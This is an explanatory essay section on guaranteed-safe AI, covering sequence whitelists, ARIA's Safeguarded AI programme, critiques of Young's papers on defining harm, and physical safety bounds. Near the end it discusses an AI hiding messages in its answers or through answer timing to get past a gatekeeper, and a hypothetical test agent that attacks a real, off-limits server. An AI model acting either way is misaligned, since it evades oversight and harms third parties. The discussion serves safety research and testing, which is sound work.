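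The difficulty of proving that a DNA synthesis machine is safe depends heavily on how "safe" is defined. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed safety proofs for such machines. Hatfield-Dodds took them to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, which he compared to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The reply proposes a narrower check of whether any protein a virus carries could help it enter a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies. In a comment, a co-author of both papers explains that he had a simpler scheme in mind, in which a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would make nothing else.

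Comparing a sequence with a list requires no knowledge of biology. If everything on the list is harmless, the machine never makes anything harmful, and no part of it needs a concept of harm. The board still needs one, and the proof can't correct the board's mistakes. But the board can take months over a decision and consult experts, which the machine can't do while it is running.

The reply is clear about which uses suit the approach:

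| Subject of the guarantee | What someone or something has to recognise during use | Defenders' view |
|---|---|---|
| Software that meets its specification | Nothing outside the computer | Already done, at great expense |
| A DNA machine that makes only listed sequences | Whether two sequences match | Feasible if nobody can tamper with the machine |
| An electrical grid that stays within safe limits | Electrical quantities | A good fit |
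| A chatbot that is safe to talk to | What a statement will do to its reader | Not promising |

According to the reply, natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems intractable. The reply also excludes problems that depend on what particular people will do. So the defenders are not claiming that anyone can soon prove the absence of harm in general.

The critic in the comments complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, and about the dangers of advanced AI when they discuss importance. He has a point, because success with a grid controller would be poor evidence that anyone can verify a general assistant. But defenders have a reason to connect the two, since verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage a human or AI attacker can do, without anyone having to specify harm in general.

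Hatfield-Dodds raises a further problem that better proofs wouldn't solve. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written software at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using systems that nobody can verify. Restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't last, because anyone can write a loop that keeps asking it which action to take next.

### Changes of plan in 2025 and 2026

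*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but it describes sound models based on physical laws as still challenging to construct. In its example of the limits of explicit definitions, a physicist who has discovered how to steer a rocket can typically write the method down as a program, but she can't do the same for how she recognises her mother.

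The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to test the approach. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that he halted the competition for a machine-learning team because he expected general AI models to acquire the necessary skills soon. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The first-round projects continue.

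Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new plan in May 2026. She explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason concerns the difficulty of defining harm, so the change doesn't prove critics right. But the programme has moved towards specifications that need no disputed human concept. An early candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof of correctness, while medical devices and energy grids remain longer-term aims.

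Ammann expects people's trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. This fits the inequality above, because if AI makes $\varepsilon$ easy to reduce, most of the remaining risk comes from the other two terms. The programme also includes research on how the people affected by a system could help decide its specification.

### Can anyone define harm completely?

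Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. Pick a situation at random, and let $O$ be the true answer to whether it is harmful and $J$ the specification's answer. The entropy $H(O)$ measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about $O$ beforehand. The mutual information $I(O;J)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever people define harm outside the specification,

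$$I(O;J) < H(O).$$

By definition, $I(O;J) = H(O) - H(O \mid J)$, so the inequality holds exactly when the specification leaves some uncertainty about the answer. Young argues that it must, because something external to a specification contains information that the specification lacks, but this premise itself needs proof. Suppose there are four equally likely requests, and a committee decides that two of them are harmful. The entropy of the answer is 1 bit. Giving the system a copy of the committee's list removes all of that uncertainty, even though the committee made the decision outside the system. Young acknowledges that the assumptions about external reference are open to challenge.

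The paper proposes $I(O;J)/H(O)$ as a measure of how well aligned a system is, where higher is better. But a system that calls every harmful request harmless and every harmless one harmful scores a perfect 1, because anyone who knows its answers can work out the right ones.

Young also suggests estimating $H(O)$ from how much people disagree, and imagines 1,000 medical decisions with an entropy of 0.8 bits. That entropy could arise when everyone agrees on which quarter of the decisions are harmful, so a perfect specification is possible. It could also arise when people split one to three on every decision, so no specification can match them all.

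A separate argument in the paper starts from ambiguity. If people give "harm" several meanings $m$ with probabilities $P(m)$, its semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_m P(m)\log_2 P(m).$$

Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment with a concept whose semantic entropy is above zero. Suppose half of us take "harm" to mean only physical injury and the other half also include financial loss, so the entropy is 1 bit. A system that provably avoids both would still avoid harm in everyone's sense of the word, even though it would sometimes refuse to act when half of us saw no reason to.

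This solution fails when every option is harmful in some sense. In Young's example, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury. Minimising total harm favours treating the five, while minimising the worst harm to any one person favours treating the one. No definition can satisfy people who disagree about which to minimise, so they have to choose a rule. This is a real limit on specifications, but the disagreement is enough to establish it without the theorem.

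### Can a system check its own interpretation?

A system given a written rule might still misunderstand its words. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) asks how hard it would be for a system to check its own understanding. In Young's model, each of $n$ ambiguous terms has two possible meanings, and a set of constraints excludes certain combinations. The problem is to determine whether at least one choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

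Young's example has three terms. "Helpful" means either doing what users ask or serving their best interests. "Honest" means either not stating falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes. "Private" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

1. A system that does what users ask needs the conversation history, so "private" can't mean not recording.
2. A system that corrects mistakes may go against what users ask, so "helpful" has to mean serving their best interests.

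Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

The proof of hardness translates 3-SAT into this problem. 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values for a list of variables that satisfy every clause, where a clause might be "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". The proof turns each variable into an ambiguous term, whose two meanings stand for true and false, and each clause into a constraint. Acceptable meanings then exist exactly when the clauses have a solution, so any fast method for determining whether such meanings exist would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of 3-SAT quickly. However, a computer can quickly check a given combination of meanings against the constraints.

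The proof is sound for the problem Young defines, which is whether the rules have some consistent reading. It doesn't show whether a system has found the reading that the authors intended. In the example, five readings are consistent, so a system could choose the wrong one and still pass the check. If the authors state which meanings they intended, no search is needed.

Worst-case hardness also doesn't mean that a particular set of rules is hard to check. Each constraint in Young's example involves only two terms, and computers can solve such problems quickly even with thousands of terms. With arbitrary constraints, twenty terms have about a million combinations, so a computer can try them all. Searching for reasoning shortcuts is similarly hard in theory but was quick on Takemura and colleagues' benchmarks.

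Young argues that a system that responds quickly to complicated rules can't be verifying them completely. That doesn't follow if the rules are few or simple, or if the developers checked them before release. Young also objects that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for inputs that make a check fail. But the developers write the rules, and they can avoid tangled ones, as Young recommends. The system can also decline any request that makes the check too slow, so an attacker could make it less useful without making it unsafe.

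For concepts, the more relevant question is whether all the consistent readings agree about the terms that matter for safety, which Young leaves for future work. In the example they don't, because "helpful" can still have either meaning. Two conflicting readings are enough to prove that they disagree, and a system that finds them could stop and ask. Young conjectures that checking for agreement is harder than finding one consistent reading, but hasn't proved it.

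### Limits that need no concept of harm

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses both arguments to motivate bounds that physical mechanisms enforce regardless of what the software does, but the case for such bounds doesn't depend on either. A 20-kilogram delivery robot has 10 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 360 at 6 metres per second. A motor that can't drive it faster than 1 metre per second therefore limits how hard it can hit someone, even if its vision system misclassifies people as shadows.

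Experts still have to decide which speed is safe, but they can do this once, with measurements, before the robot is in use. The limit also covers only harms that depend on speed, so it won't stop the robot from blocking a fire exit or delivering the wrong medicine. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that our notion of safety has to become more nuanced as robots become more capable. If a robot can only roll along a pavement, it has few ways to hurt people, and a speed limit deals with many of them. There are many more ways it could hurt people if it can also cook, lift patients and handle medicines.

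*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes defining permitted regions of a conversation, much as control engineers define a set of safe states, because current safety classifiers can't guarantee that a conversation will stay safe from one turn to the next. The boundary of such a region is hard to locate because, unlike a robot measuring its distance from a wall, a system must recognise manipulation before it can measure how far a conversation is from it.

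Designers can limit how much an AI communicates without having to judge what it says. The reply to the critics considers an AI that might hide messages in its answers. If the gatekeeper accepts only answers with a proof that they are both correct and unique, the AI's only choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. If instead there are 1,000 correct delivery schedules, its choice among them could convey about 10 bits. A commenter points out that the AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer, so the designers would have to control the timing too. This approach might work for mathematical and planning problems, but few requests to an assistant have a single correct answer.

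### Misjudging a situation, or going ahead anyway

Developers test some AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, by asking them to break into simulated computer networks. Suppose a mistake in the test's settings leaves a real company's server within reach, and the agent breaks into it. The agent may have believed the server was part of the exercise, or it may have recognised that the server was real and off limits and attacked it anyway.

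Anyone who sees only the attack faces the same problem as the person watching Alice. Different beliefs combined with different preferences can produce the same behaviour. If the developers assume that the agent knew what they knew, they may conclude that a merely confused agent is willing to attack real companies. If they assume that it was confused, they may overlook an agent that ignores its limits.

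Developers can check for misjudgement by testing the agent's concepts of "real" and "authorised". This is easier than testing for harm, because the testers know which servers are real, and the owners can state what they have permitted. Testers can vary the addresses, company names and wording of the instructions, and count how often the agent is wrong. If a simulation looks exactly like a real system, the developers have to either give the agent the missing information, such as a list of permitted addresses, or require it to treat any doubtful server as real.

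None of this helps with an agent that recognises an action is unauthorised and takes it anyway, because such an agent would answer every question about authorisation correctly. Developers have to test how it acts, especially when ignoring a limit would help it complete its task.

An experiment can help separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent attacks the off-limits server in 30 out of 100 runs in a sealed copy of the network. The testers then repeat the runs with a clear notice that the server belongs to someone else and the agent must not touch it. If the attacks fall to two, most of the original attacks probably came from misjudgement. If 28 remain, a lack of information wasn't the main cause. Even then, the agent may have thought the notice was part of the exercise, so the testers would also need evidence of what it believed. They could look in its written reasoning or its activations,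 but both can mislead.

Blocking the network connection works against both kinds of failure. An ordinary program can check each address against the permitted list and refuse any that isn't on it, without judging whether an attack would be harmful or what the agent intends. The block protects the company only if the list is correct and the agent has no way around it.
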